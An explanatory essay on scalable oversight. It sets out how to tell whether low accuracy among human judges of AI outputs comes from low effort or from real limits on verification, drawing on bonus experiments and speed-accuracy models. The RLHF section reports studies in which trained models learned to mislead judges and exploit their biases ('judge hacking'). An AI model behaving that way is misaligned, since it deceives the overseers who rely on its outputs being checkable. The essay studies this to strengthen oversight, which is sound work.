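# Telling low judge effort apart from genuine limits on verifying AI outputs

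## What a judging experiment measures, and why low accuracy is ambiguous

Developers of AI systems rely on judges, who may be people or AI models, to decide whether a system's outputs are correct. They use these verdicts to evaluate models before release and to train them. Judging gets harder as systems take on harder tasks, such as writing a long program or analyzing a point of contract law. A field called scalable oversight studies how a weaker judge can supervise a more knowledgeable system. Much of the field's evidence comes from experiments that measure how often judges are right, and in many of them accuracy is low.

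Low accuracy has two broad explanations. The outputs may be so hard to check that nobody in the judges' position would have done much better. Or the judges may have been capable of doing better but didn't because they were bored, rushed or new to the work. These problems have very different remedies, and accuracy alone doesn't show which one is present.

### From an AI output to a score

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three raters specially trained in fact verification marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Their majority verdict became the gold label, the answer that experimenters treat as correct when they score a judge. Then 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, researched the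 sentences online and gave their own verdicts. They were not selected for skill at fact-checking. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the gold label and as an error otherwise, even if it was "can't confidently assess". Accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched, was 75.1%.

Whether a judge's accuracy is good depends on what the judge would score without checking anything. In a hypothetical experiment, an AI picks one of two possible answers to each question and argues for it, and judges who read the argument name the correct answer 62% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so the judges are 12 points above chance.

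The right baseline can be higher than chance. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the AI's own answer was right on three of the four questions each participant saw, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. Anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%. Participants questioned the AI at length and scored 71%. A score of 62% in that study would be well below what a participant could get by agreeing without checking. For simplicity, the AI in the invented experiment is right on half the questions, so blind agreement also scores 50%.

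Judges' prior beliefs also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading arguments for both. They chose correctly 41.3% of the time before and 57.6% after. The arguments raised accuracy by about 16 points, but the final figure was only 7.6 points above chance because the judges had started below chance, many of them with a mistaken belief about the subject.

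Accuracy also combines two kinds of error: accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept. Say the invented experiment has 200 questions, with the AI right on 100 and wrong on 100. An accuracy of 62% means 124 correct verdicts. One group of judges might accept 62 of the right answers and reject 62 of the wrong ones, which is a false positive rate of 38%. A more trusting group might accept 90 right answers and reject only 34 wrong ones. Their accuracy is the same, but their false positive rate is 66%, which is much worse for safety.

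Many experiments vary the kind of argument that judges see. In debate, two experts or models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single expert or model argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The invented experiment is a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the everyday case of someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer has the same structure. The chatbot is presumably wrong less than half the time, though.

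### What could lie behind the 62%

Suppose the judges settle 24 of every 100 questions by checking and toss a coin on the other 76. On average, they will get 24 + 38 = 62 right. Their expected score is the same whether they were unable to verify the other 76 or didn't try.

Telling low effort apart from a genuine limit on verification requires separating a judge's effort from their ability. Effort is the time and attention a judge puts into checking an item, which the judge could have increased. Ability is how well the judge can do on the item at full effort, given their knowledge, training and tools. As a group of judges puts in more effort, its accuracy approaches a ceiling. If that ceiling stays low even for motivated, trained judges with ample time, the task has a verification limit. An accuracy of 62% establishes such a limit only if the judges were near their ceiling and better judges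 would have had about the same ceiling.

The simplest explanation is that the judges didn't try. A participant on a flat fee earns as much for a quick guess as for a careful check. Recchia and colleagues list uneven commitment among Prolific participants as a possible reason for their disappointing results. The feedback that companies collect from crowds may be worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes much of it as coming from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on a judgment. If low effort explains the 62%, the experiment hasn't shown how checkable the AI's answers are, and the remedy is better pay or better management. An employer can reward accuracy, or mix in known-answer items (questions with a planted error or an answer known for certain) and drop the judges who fail them.

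Willing judges can also run out of time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judges had three minutes to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used the full three minutes, so they weren't rushing, but few people can read that much text carefully in that time, let alone weigh an argument about it. If the invented judges were in this position, the experimenter would need to give them more time per question. That may be expensive, and a developer with millions of outputs to grade may decide against it, but judges with enough time could still check the outputs.

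Judges may also lack the necessary knowledge or training, however hard they concentrate. Practice alone can change accuracy. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test without AI assistance on the same pool of participants, by then more experienced, accuracy on the same sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of the gain may reflect which participants returned. A reader who saw only the first round could have taken 75.1% for a property of the task. If missing knowledge or training explains the 62% in the invented case, the right response would be to train the judges or hire others, and to report the 62% as the accuracy of this particular group.

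Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong and checking would have helped. It isn't always laziness, though it can look that way because agreeing is quick. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had participants spend about 20 minutes per question on web research after reading an AI's answer. Participants became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong, and this held in a group that earned a $15 bonus for every correct response. The likely cause is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Participants seemed to treat each true detail in the AI's argument as support for its conclusion.

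More pay or time may do little for judges like these, but changing what they see might help. Jain and colleagues found that showing judges the AI fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Judges who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided judges on the items the AI got wrong. So if the 62% comes from misplaced trust, redesigning the judge's screen is worth trying before anything more ambitious.

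The judges may also have been right more often than their score suggests, if some of the gold labels were wrong. Experts should therefore regrade the items before anyone tries to explain the score.

The remaining explanation is a verification limit, meaning that the available checks are inadequate. It is the only one of these explanations that calls for new oversight methods. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two failure rates in its formal guarantees: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Diligence lowers only the second. For example, a faulty program can pass every test a judge runs, even if the judge runs them all correctly. Even this may not show a limit, since a judge with another hour might have written a test that caught the fault.

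*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction for training on human judgments. It classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, along with problems in selecting and training judges. It classes people's inability to evaluate difficult work as fundamental, meaning that a full solution needs a different kind of method. It also classes the fact that people can be misled as fundamental, which seems right when a model is under pressure to mislead, but too pessimistic when hiding the AI's verdict from judges is enough to prevent the problem.

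The distinction matters because the new methods are not ready to use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Someone who interprets 62% accuracy as a verification limit is in effect asking developers to build and prove a new method, when paying judges bonuses or giving them more time might have been enough.

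Real judges will often fit several of these descriptions at once. They may skim the easy questions, run out of time on the long ones, and face a few they couldn't settle with any amount of time. Better pay would then raise their accuracy above 62%, but there would still be a limit on how high it could go.

### Blaming laziness for a real limit

The reverse error is just as easy to make. An experimenter sees 62% accuracy, remembers that online participants click through surveys, and concludes that conscientious judges would have judged accurately.

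In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this assumption on four kinds of problem that people are known to get wrong, including judgments that require attention to base rates (how common something is to begin with). They compared how 1,236 college students in Nairobi performed under ordinary stakes and under stakes 100 times as high, worth more than a month's income to the students. With the very high stakes, students took 40% longer to respond, which the researchers treat as a proxy for effort, but their performance improved very slightly or not at all. The problems were reasoning puzzles rather than AI outputs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to judging. But it shows that people can try visibly harder for a lot of money and still make the same mistakes.

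If the invented judges are like those students, a large bonus will make them take longer but raise their score only to perhaps 63%. Wasting the bonus would do less harm than misreading the original 62%. A developer who blamed that score on laziness would keep trusting human review, reasoning that its own reviewers are professionals, and wrong answers would keep getting through.

### When the verdicts become the reward

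Judges' errors do the most damage when a developer trains on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human verdicts on a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those verdicts, and then adjust the first model so that the predictor scores it highly. Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that this procedure tends to blur:

- *R\**, the reward for actually being correct, which careful evaluators without a time limit can usually establish, at a cost too high for large-scale training;
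- *R*<sup>human</sup>, the verdict of an individual judge under time pressure;
- *R*<sup>train</sup>, the automatic imitation of human verdicts that the model really trains against.

Developers want the first but optimise the third. The predictor learns to accept whatever judges wrongly accept, and the model is rewarded for producing it. The trusting group in the invented experiment would approve a wrong answer about two times in three. According to Michael and colleagues, if annotators can't distinguish true outputs from false ones, training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Carro and colleagues use "judge hacking" to mean a model exploiting a judge's biases.

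On Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model was hardly more accurate after RLHF, but the share of its wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The predictor in that run had learned from evaluators who had no time limit and were told to do their best, so haste in the training labels is not an obvious cause, although the predictor may have imitated those evaluators badly. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the resulting model's wrong answers misled judges far less often.

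What a developer should buy therefore depends on the cause of the judges' errors. Human labels are expensive, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, so developers have a reason to settle for quick ones. If haste or indifference caused the errors, paying labelers more and giving them more time will fix the reward. If a verification limit caused them, buying more of the same labels will repeat the errors, and the model will learn them more thoroughly. Training can also change how hard the outputs are to judge. On the programming task, judges always had ten minutes per program, but they misjudged 31.3% of the model's programs before RLHF and 45.7% after it.

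## How effort, time and skill combine into accuracy

A short formula shows how two groups of judges can both score 62% when one group could do far better and the other couldn't. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to judges of AI outputs. It covers questions with two possible answers, where guessing scores 50%:

*A*(*t*) = 0.5 + (*C* − 0.5)(1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup>)

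*A*(*t*) is accuracy after *t* minutes of real effort per question, *C* is the ceiling accuracy, and *k* is the speed of checking. With no effort, the last bracket is zero and accuracy is 50%. As *t* grows, the bracket approaches 1 and accuracy approaches *C*. Each extra minute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to *C*, so early minutes add more than late ones. A judge who keeps a question open for ten minutes but reads for only three has *t* = 3.

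Psychologists use curves of this shape to describe how accuracy grows with time in fast laboratory tasks. Experimenters often control the timing by having participants hold their answer until a tone sounds. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits the general equation to Wickelgren and describes it as widely used. The version above omits the full equation's brief initial delay, during which accuracy is still at chance. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of sentence processing, explains that 1/*k* is the time people take, after the delay, to cover about 63% of the distance to their ceiling. This time is ten minutes if *k* is 0.1 per minute and one minute if *k* is 1 per minute.

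### Two groups with the same score

Group 1, the slow judges, can get nearly everything right but need a long time. Group 2, the stuck judges, quickly find everything they can and then stop improving.

| Minutes of real effort | Slow judges (*C* = 0.95, *k* = 0.1) | Stuck judges (*C* = 0.62, *k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| 10 | 78.4% | 62.0% |
| 30 | 92.8% | 62.0% |

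When everyone gets three minutes, both groups reach about 62% accuracy, so an experimenter can't tell them apart. A second measurement at 30 minutes shows a 31-point gap.

The two measurements have to be far apart in time allowed, though. Between three and four minutes, the slow judges gain only about 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, an experimenter would need roughly 3,600 independent verdicts at each duration. A smaller experiment would probably find no significant effect from the extra minute, making it look as if the slow judges had reached the limit of their ability.

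People who design school and aptitude tests have the same problem. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, distinguish the "effective ability" someone displays on a test from the "target ability" the test is meant to measure. Low motivation can push effective ability below target ability. They also point out that the ranking of test takers can change with how fast they work, as in the table, where the stuck judges are ahead at one minute. Working out how a particular person trades speed for accuracy requires observing that person at several speeds, which ordinary tests don't do.

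Measuring the trade-off between speed and accuracy takes an experiment that varies the available time, according to De Boeck and Jeon (2019) in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*. Comparing a judge's quick verdicts with their slow ones is no substitute, because a judge may be slow on a question because they are stuck. In the test data that De Boeck and Jeon reviewed, accuracy rose with response time up to a point and then fell, but this doesn't show that thinking for longer makes people less accurate.

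The formula also assumes that some judges will stay below 100% however long they work. *A Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff Hierarchical Model Based on Cognitive Experiment* (Guo, Luo and Yu, 2020) provides modest support for this. It fits a similar curve, with a ceiling that depends on ability, to the answers of 320 people on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. This curve fitted the data better than a model in which anyone can approach a perfect score by taking long enough. However, the study didn't vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how the weaker test takers would have done with more time.

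### When a bonus changes effort

So far *t* has been something the experimenter sets. Usually judges choose it themselves. Say a judge earns a bonus *b* for each correct verdict, and every minute of checking costs them *c*, in boredom or in money they could be earning elsewhere. Another minute is worthwhile as long as the extra bonus they expect from it exceeds its cost. They stop when the two are equal:

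*b* × *k*(*C* − 0.5)e<sup>−*kt*</sup> = *c*

The expression after *b* is the slope of the accuracy curve, or how fast accuracy is rising at that moment. Suppose the judges could earn $12 an hour on other work, so a minute costs them 20 cents. After three minutes, a slow judge is gaining about 3.3 percentage points a minute. With a $1 bonus, that gain is worth only about 3 cents, so they stop. The bonus would have to exceed about $6 per question to keep them going, and at $15 they would work for about 12 minutes and reach 82%. A stuck judge at three minutes is gaining only 0.6 points a minute and would need a bonus of about $33 to continue.

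Under the condition, a bonus has no effect in three situations. The curve may be flat, so that more effort doesn't improve accuracy. The bonus may be too small. A time limit may also already keep judges from working longer. For example, the slow judge who would work for 12 minutes at $15 can't do so if the experimenter collects answers after three. Wen and colleagues' reading task looks like this last case, because judges used all of their three minutes. Even then, a bonus could help judges who spend part of that time daydreaming.

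An experimenter can find out whether a bonus is too small before recruiting anyone. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), a paper on chart-reading experiments, defines the "incentive to consult" information as the expected pay of someone who uses it perfectly minus the expected pay of someone who ignores it. With a $1 bonus, a slow judge at the accuracy ceiling expects 95 cents per question and a guesser expects 50, so checking adds at most 45 cents, and getting close to that takes more than half an hour. The incentive is smaller if the AI is usually right. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, where agreeing with the AI every time would have scored 75%, a $1 bonus would have paid at most 25 cents more for perfect checking than for none.

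*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) uses this reasoning to explain some of the pessimism about whether paying participants helps. If the information adds little to the expected score, even a perfectly rational participant has little reason to look at it, so researchers should expect pay to make little difference.

Many studies don't pay for accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. Researchers mostly set the amounts without explaining them. Without a bonus for accuracy, *b* in the formula is zero, and effort depends on whatever else makes participants want to be right, such as interest or pride. These motives can be strong, so a bonus may add little.

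There is evidence that judges weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people over-relied on an AI less when the bonus for doing the task properly was larger, and more when the AI's explanations were harder to understand. It concluded that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". But judges can only act on the gain they *believe* another minute would bring, so someone who is wrongly sure of an answer will expect no gain from checking further, however large the bonus.

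### What 74 experiments found about pay

Economists generally pay experimental participants according to performance because they believe people won't think hard for free. Psychologists have tended to assume that participants are already motivated and that more effort often wouldn't help them. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied performance pay. The most common result was no effect on average performance, though pay helped in many tasks and hurt in a few.

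They explain the pattern with three terms from the economics of production. Labor is mental effort. Capital is the know-how a person brings, such as a method for solving the problem. Production is what the task requires. Pay increases labor, but more labor improves answers only if the person has the right capital for the task. In the accuracy formula, labor corresponds to *t*, while capital and the task together determine *C* and *k*.

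One of the experiments they describe shows that how much extra effort improves accuracy depends on the task. Libby and Lipe had participants study 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company's accounts, then either recall them from memory or pick them out of a longer list. Participants on performance pay worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. On average, they recalled clearly more items (12.0 against 9.8) but recognized barely more (16.3 against 15.8).

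Higher pay also failed to improve performance in two tasks for opposite reasons. In a mental arithmetic task, it made participants' pupils widen, a sign of effort, but didn't raise their accuracy, which was already 88% at low pay. In an experiment by Samuelson and Bazerman, participants bid for a company whose seller knew its value better than they did. Real money didn't improve the bids, because the best bid is extremely hard to work out. When higher pay doesn't improve accuracy, the task could therefore be very easy or very hard, and the level of accuracy is needed to tell which.

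The cases where pay did harm count against the assumption that *A*(*t*) can only rise. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honors, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Participants paid for accuracy tended to abandon the formula for their own judgment, and did a few points worse than unpaid participants. Judges of an AI that is usually right could make the same mistake, overruling it more often because they are trying harder.

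Camerer and Hogarth's review found that going from no performance pay to a little made a difference more often than going from a little to a lot, so adding a bonus to a flat-fee judging study is more likely to help than doubling an existing bonus. Pay also often narrowed the spread of results when the average didn't move, probably by reducing the number of careless answers. An experimenter who looks only at the average would miss that. A few of the experiments also suggest that experience from one earlier session had about the same effect as at least tripling the stakes.

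Camerer and Hogarth's review counts studies that they knew of or found in four economics journals, and does not pool the results statistically. They acknowledge that small studies may have missed real effects, so "no effect" is probably too strong in some cases. None of the tasks involved judging an AI. Their general account is more useful here than their count.

### Reading the result of a bonus or a longer deadline

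An experimenter who offers judges a bonus or extends their deadline has to measure both effort and accuracy, because the change may not increase effort, and more effort may not improve accuracy. Measuring whether the treatment changed effort as intended is called a manipulation check. It might use time spent or sources opened.

| Effort | Accuracy | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
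| Rose | Rose | Low effort or short time caused part of the original shortfall | Whether still more effort would raise accuracy further |
| Rose | Stayed flat | This much extra effort, spent in this way, doesn't help these judges | Whether a much larger increase, a better strategy or better-trained judges would help |
| Unchanged | Stayed flat | Nothing about whether effort matters | Whether these judges could have done better by trying harder |

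An experiment that pays judges for accuracy tests whether effort matters only if the payment changes their effort. A bonus of $1 per correct answer will leave the slow judges at three minutes and 62% accuracy, although 30 minutes would take them to 93%. The stuck judges will also stay at 62% with the same bonus. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might report that judges "did no better even when paid", which would be true of both groups and would suggest a verification limit in both. Some judges may not respond to a bonus because they know that checking is hopeless, but others will have found the bonus too small, run into the time limit, or been trying as hard as they could from the start.

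When effort rises and accuracy doesn't, there is better evidence of a genuine limit, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort rose. Enke and colleagues found that response times rose 40% under very high stakes. The same increase would take the slow judges from 3 minutes to 4.2 and raise their accuracy from about 62% to 65%, a gain that many experiments are too small to detect.

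A bad checking strategy can also produce this pattern. A judge assessing an AI's answer about a contract might respond to a bonus by reading the AI's argument three times instead of once, and finish more confident but no more accurate. Another judge might look up the clause the AI cited and see within two minutes that the AI misstated it. The first judge's accuracy levels off at a low level because rereading can improve it only so much, not because the answer is hard to verify. That judge needs training, because higher pay will only lead to more rereading.

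Researchers can test whether judges lack a useful strategy by teaching it to some of them. Camerer and Hogarth describe a bargaining experiment that did this with backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back from it. Participants who were taught the method behaved differently from those who weren't. So the untaught participants hadn't been using it, but a short explanation was enough for people to learn it. If a similar explanation made judges more accurate, their failure to improve with higher pay would be little evidence about whether the outputs can be verified.

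### Splitting a shortfall into three gaps

Once an experimenter has results for different levels of effort and skill, they can divide the distance between the observed accuracy and 100%. Suppose that the judges score 62% at first, that the same judges score 78% with good pay and ample time, and that experts with the same pay and time score 93%. The 38-point shortfall then has three parts:

- an effort gap of 16 points (62% to 78%), which the original judges could close themselves;
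- a skill gap of 15 points (78% to 93%), which takes more knowledge or training;
- a remaining gap of 7 points (93% to 100%), which even the experts didn't close.

Only the remaining gap might reflect a limit on verification, and wrong gold labels may account for some of it. Treating the original 62% as the limit would have wrongly attributed to it 31 points that better-paid or better-trained judges could recover. The split between effort and skill also depends on accurate measurements. If the original judges could have gone beyond 78% with another hour, some of the apparent skill gap is due to effort.

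The skill gap can be divided further. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) does something similar for people bidding in auctions using a chart of competitors' bids. It compares their results with those of an ideal bidder who reads the chart correctly, and with those of a hypothetical bidder who makes the best use of the information in the participants' own behavior. If the participants do badly but the hypothetical bidder would do well, the participants learned something useful from the chart but bid poorly. A judge can fail in the same way, by feeling less sure about most of the wrong answers but accepting them anyway. That judge may need a stricter rule for accepting answers more than further knowledge of the subject.

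The sizes of the effort and skill gaps also depend on which one the experimenter closes first. Suppose the experimenter also tests experts under the original conditions, with a flat fee and three minutes per question, and they score 85%:

| | Flat fee, three minutes | Good pay, ample time |
|---|---|---|
| Original judges | 62% | 78% |
| Experts | 85% | 93% |

The order of the changes affects how the 31-point gain is divided between effort and skill. Improving the conditions first adds 16 points for effort, and bringing in experts then adds 15 for skill. Bringing in experts first adds 23 points, and improving their conditions then adds only 8, so skill appears to matter nearly three times as much as effort.

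Skill can replace effort. Camerer and Hogarth give the example of finding the cheapest route through a network of stops. A person can list every route and compare the costs, but someone who knows to start at the destination and work backwards gets the same answer with much less work. Similarly, an expert may recognize in a minute a bad argument that an ordinary judge would need half an hour to take apart, so extra time helps the expert less.

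In other tasks, skill makes effort more valuable. Camerer and Hogarth cite an experiment by Awasthi and Pratt in which a small payment for correct answers reduced the average error rate only slightly, from 46% to 41%. But participants who scored high on a test of perceptual skill cut their errors from 44% to 21%, while the others didn't improve. If judging works like this, experts on a flat fee might skim and score 66%, barely better than non-experts. Switching to experts before changing the pay would then seem to add 4 points, and paying them for correct answers would add another 27.

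Reporting all four cells of the table avoids the need to choose an order. If the budget doesn't cover all four, the right order depends on the decision being made. A developer that wants to know what its current reviewers could achieve should first give them better pay and more time. A developer considering replacing them with specialists on the same schedule should test the specialists under that schedule.

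Over time, effort can also build skill. Most experiments last a few hours, too short for participants to learn much, so Camerer and Hogarth treat them as measuring the effect of pay with know-how held fixed. A reviewer who earns more for accuracy all year has a reason to take a course or ask a colleague for advice. So if a bonus doesn't close a gap in accuracy in one afternoon, steady pay for accuracy still might.

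## Paying judges for accuracy

Paying some judges for accuracy and comparing them with judges whose pay doesn't depend on it can show whether judges could have tried harder. Researchers seldom do this. Of the 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, only 12 discussed the possible effects of incentives, and only a few deliberately varied the pay. One of those few found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake did not affect how much people trusted a model. The review covers work up to November 2023. The bonus experiment closest to the routine grading of AI outputs came later, from the fact-checking project at Google DeepMind.

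### A bonus for fact-checkers

The project mainly aimed to find out how human and AI fact-checkers could share the work. Jain and colleagues built the AI fact-checker by training Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model on human-written demonstrations. The fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations and then rates the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

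The AI's answers matched the gold labels on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, a much higher rate than individual human judges achieved. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, and people did better. A developer combining AI and human judgments would send those 280 sentences to people, so the researchers report the bonus results only for those sentences.

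The sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. In one example, the answer explains why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Judges saw the whole answer and researched that sentence online. They chose from several ratings, such as "unsupported" or "disputed", which the researchers then reduced to accurate or inaccurate. For the gold labels, the researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three trained raters thought contained nothing to check.

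Judges without a bonus already had reasons to work carefully. The researchers paid for time rather than for each sentence, so nobody earned more by rushing. In a tutorial, they explained why fact-checking AI matters and asked judges to spend more time on fewer sentences. Judges also had to pass a quiz before starting. In this round of experiments, they rated about 14 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes. A bonus therefore had less room to improve their effort than it would among people who earn a few cents per click.

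A separate group from the same pool did the same task at the same time, but these judges could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. A week later, the researchers offered the same bonus to judges who had help from the AI fact-checker. Some saw its search results and selected quotations, while others also saw its reasoning and verdict.

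| Judges | No bonus | Bonus | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% | .302 |
| Unaided, on sentences the AI got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% | .049 |
| Shown search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% | .749 |

The *p* column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the bonus had no effect. Judges who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 69.8% without a bonus and slightly less with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

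The bonus also seemed to slow judges down, by about the same amount with and without AI help. Jain and colleagues plot the working times but report no statistical test of the slowdown. The slowdown is the closest thing the experiment has to a manipulation check. It suggests that the bonus changed judges' effort, but doesn't show by how much.

### How big a gain the experiment could have missed

Jain and colleagues write that the bonus "did not increase" overall accuracy, but a short calculation shows that their data are compatible with a sizeable increase.

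Their statistical model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. An accuracy of 67.3% is a ratio of about 2.06 to 1, or log-odds of 0.72. The estimated effect of the bonus is 0.132, with a standard error of 0.128, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from −0.12 to 0.38. Adding those limits to 0.72 gives 0.60 and 1.10, which convert to accuracies of about 65% and 75%. The conversion is approximate because the model allows for differences between individual judges. Centring the interval on the raw scores instead would lower both ends by about a percentage point.

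So the bonus may have lowered accuracy by two or three points or raised it by seven or eight. Judges reached 73.3% with search results and quotations, the most effective help the researchers found for these sentences. Judges who came back later with more practice reached 74.1%. Both figures fall inside the interval, so the bonus could have helped as much as either.

The experiment rules out a very large effect. Judges without a bonus gave wrong verdicts 32.7% of the time, and even at the top of the interval, the bonus would have removed only about a quarter of those errors. This counts against the idea that most of the errors came from low effort that a bonus of an hour's pay would have corrected.

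With a standard error of 0.128, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about seven points. Detecting a three-point gain with the same probability would have required six to seven times as much data. A three-point gain would still matter to a developer who collects labels by the million.

The form of the bonus may also have weakened its effect. Suppose a judge rates 14 sentences in an hour and gets 70% right on average. They would need 12 correct verdicts to reach the 80% threshold, and would have a 16% chance of doing so. If working harder raised their accuracy to 75%, the chance would rise to 28%. The extra five points of accuracy would be worth about 12% of an hour's pay, assuming the researchers based the bonus on an hour's work. A judge who stopped at six sentences would need only five right, and would have a 42% chance even at 70% accuracy. Even without calculating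 these odds, many judges may have sensed that the bonus depended heavily on luck. Paying for each correct verdict avoids this problem because every improvement earns something.

A bonus can also raise the score without improving anyone's checking. Because "can't confidently assess" counts as an error, a judge who wants the bonus has a reason to guess instead, and will sometimes guess right. Part of the 1.6-point rise could have come from such guesses.

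### The sentences the AI got wrong

On the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, unaided judges scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. These judges never saw the AI's verdict, so its mistakes only identify a set of sentences that people also found harder. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus appeared to improve performance on harder examples.

This is plausible, since extra effort can't help much on easy sentences. But the evidence is weak. The estimated effect is 0.342 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.174, which gives an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.68, or from 61% to 76% accuracy. If the bonus had no effect, testing it separately on the sentences the AI got right and the ones it got wrong would still give roughly a 10% chance of at least one *p*-value below .05. A standard correction for two tests would require *p* to be below .025.

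The results on the sentences the AI got right also fit this interpretation poorly. The overall scores and the scores on the AI's mistakes together imply that judges' accuracy on these sentences fell from 71.3% to about 70% with the bonus. The drop may be noise, but the bonus may also have made judges stricter, so that they marked more sentences as inaccurate. If most of the AI's mistakes were false sentences that it had passed as accurate, stricter judges would do better on those sentences and worse on the rest, without checking any more skilfully. Separate figures for true and false sentences would help to settle this. So would a direct test of whether the bonus affected accuracy differently on the sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong, which Jain and colleagues don't report.

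The bonus did not improve the accuracy of judges who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict when these were wrong. Without a bonus, these judges were right slightly less than half the time, compared with 61.4% for unaided judges. Jain and colleagues use this gap to measure over-reliance. With the bonus, the gap in log-odds grew from 0.77 to 1.11, but almost all of the growth came from unaided judges improving, so it does not show that paying judges made over-reliance worse. The bonus may not have helped the judges who saw the AI's verdict because what they read had convinced them.

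Jain and colleagues also conclude that the bonus "decreased the positive effect of assistance", but their experiment gives little evidence for this. The search results and quotations added 6 points to accuracy without a bonus, which was statistically significant, and 3.5 points with a bonus, which was not. The two gains differ by only 0.18 in log-odds, less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.19).

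### A bonus that nobody earned

Recchia and colleagues offered a bonus in their first study, but not for correct answers. The 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and spent about seven minutes on a typical question. In a 2 by 2 design, half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, and half of each resulting group learned that they could earn a £6 bonus on top of their £18.16 fee.

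To earn the £6 bonus, a participant had to question the AI in a way that another AI could copy. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of the participant's conversation, told it to imitate the participant's strategy, and tested it on 72 similar questions. The participant earned the bonus if GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points from its usual 75%. The highest accuracy was 84.9%, so nobody earned it.

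Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on whether participants answered correctly, the probability they gave to the correct answer, or how far they followed the AI. But the bonus didn't directly reward accuracy, so Recchia and colleagues give it too much weight when they remark that participants failed to beat the AI's own accuracy even when they knew about it. Someone who checked carefully and got all four questions right would still have earned nothing unless their transcript improved the model, and it isn't obvious how a participant would do that. To find out whether judges could be more accurate, an experimenter has to pay them for accuracy.

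The study would have struggled to detect a modest effect in any case. Each half of the participants gave 384 answers, so the difference in accuracy between the halves has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, treating the answers as independent. The researchers also replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question, as planned. This is a sensible way to get usable data, but it removes the people whose effort a bonus was most likely to change. If the bonus had persuaded some hasty participants to slow down, replacing the hasty participants in the other group would have hidden part of the benefit.

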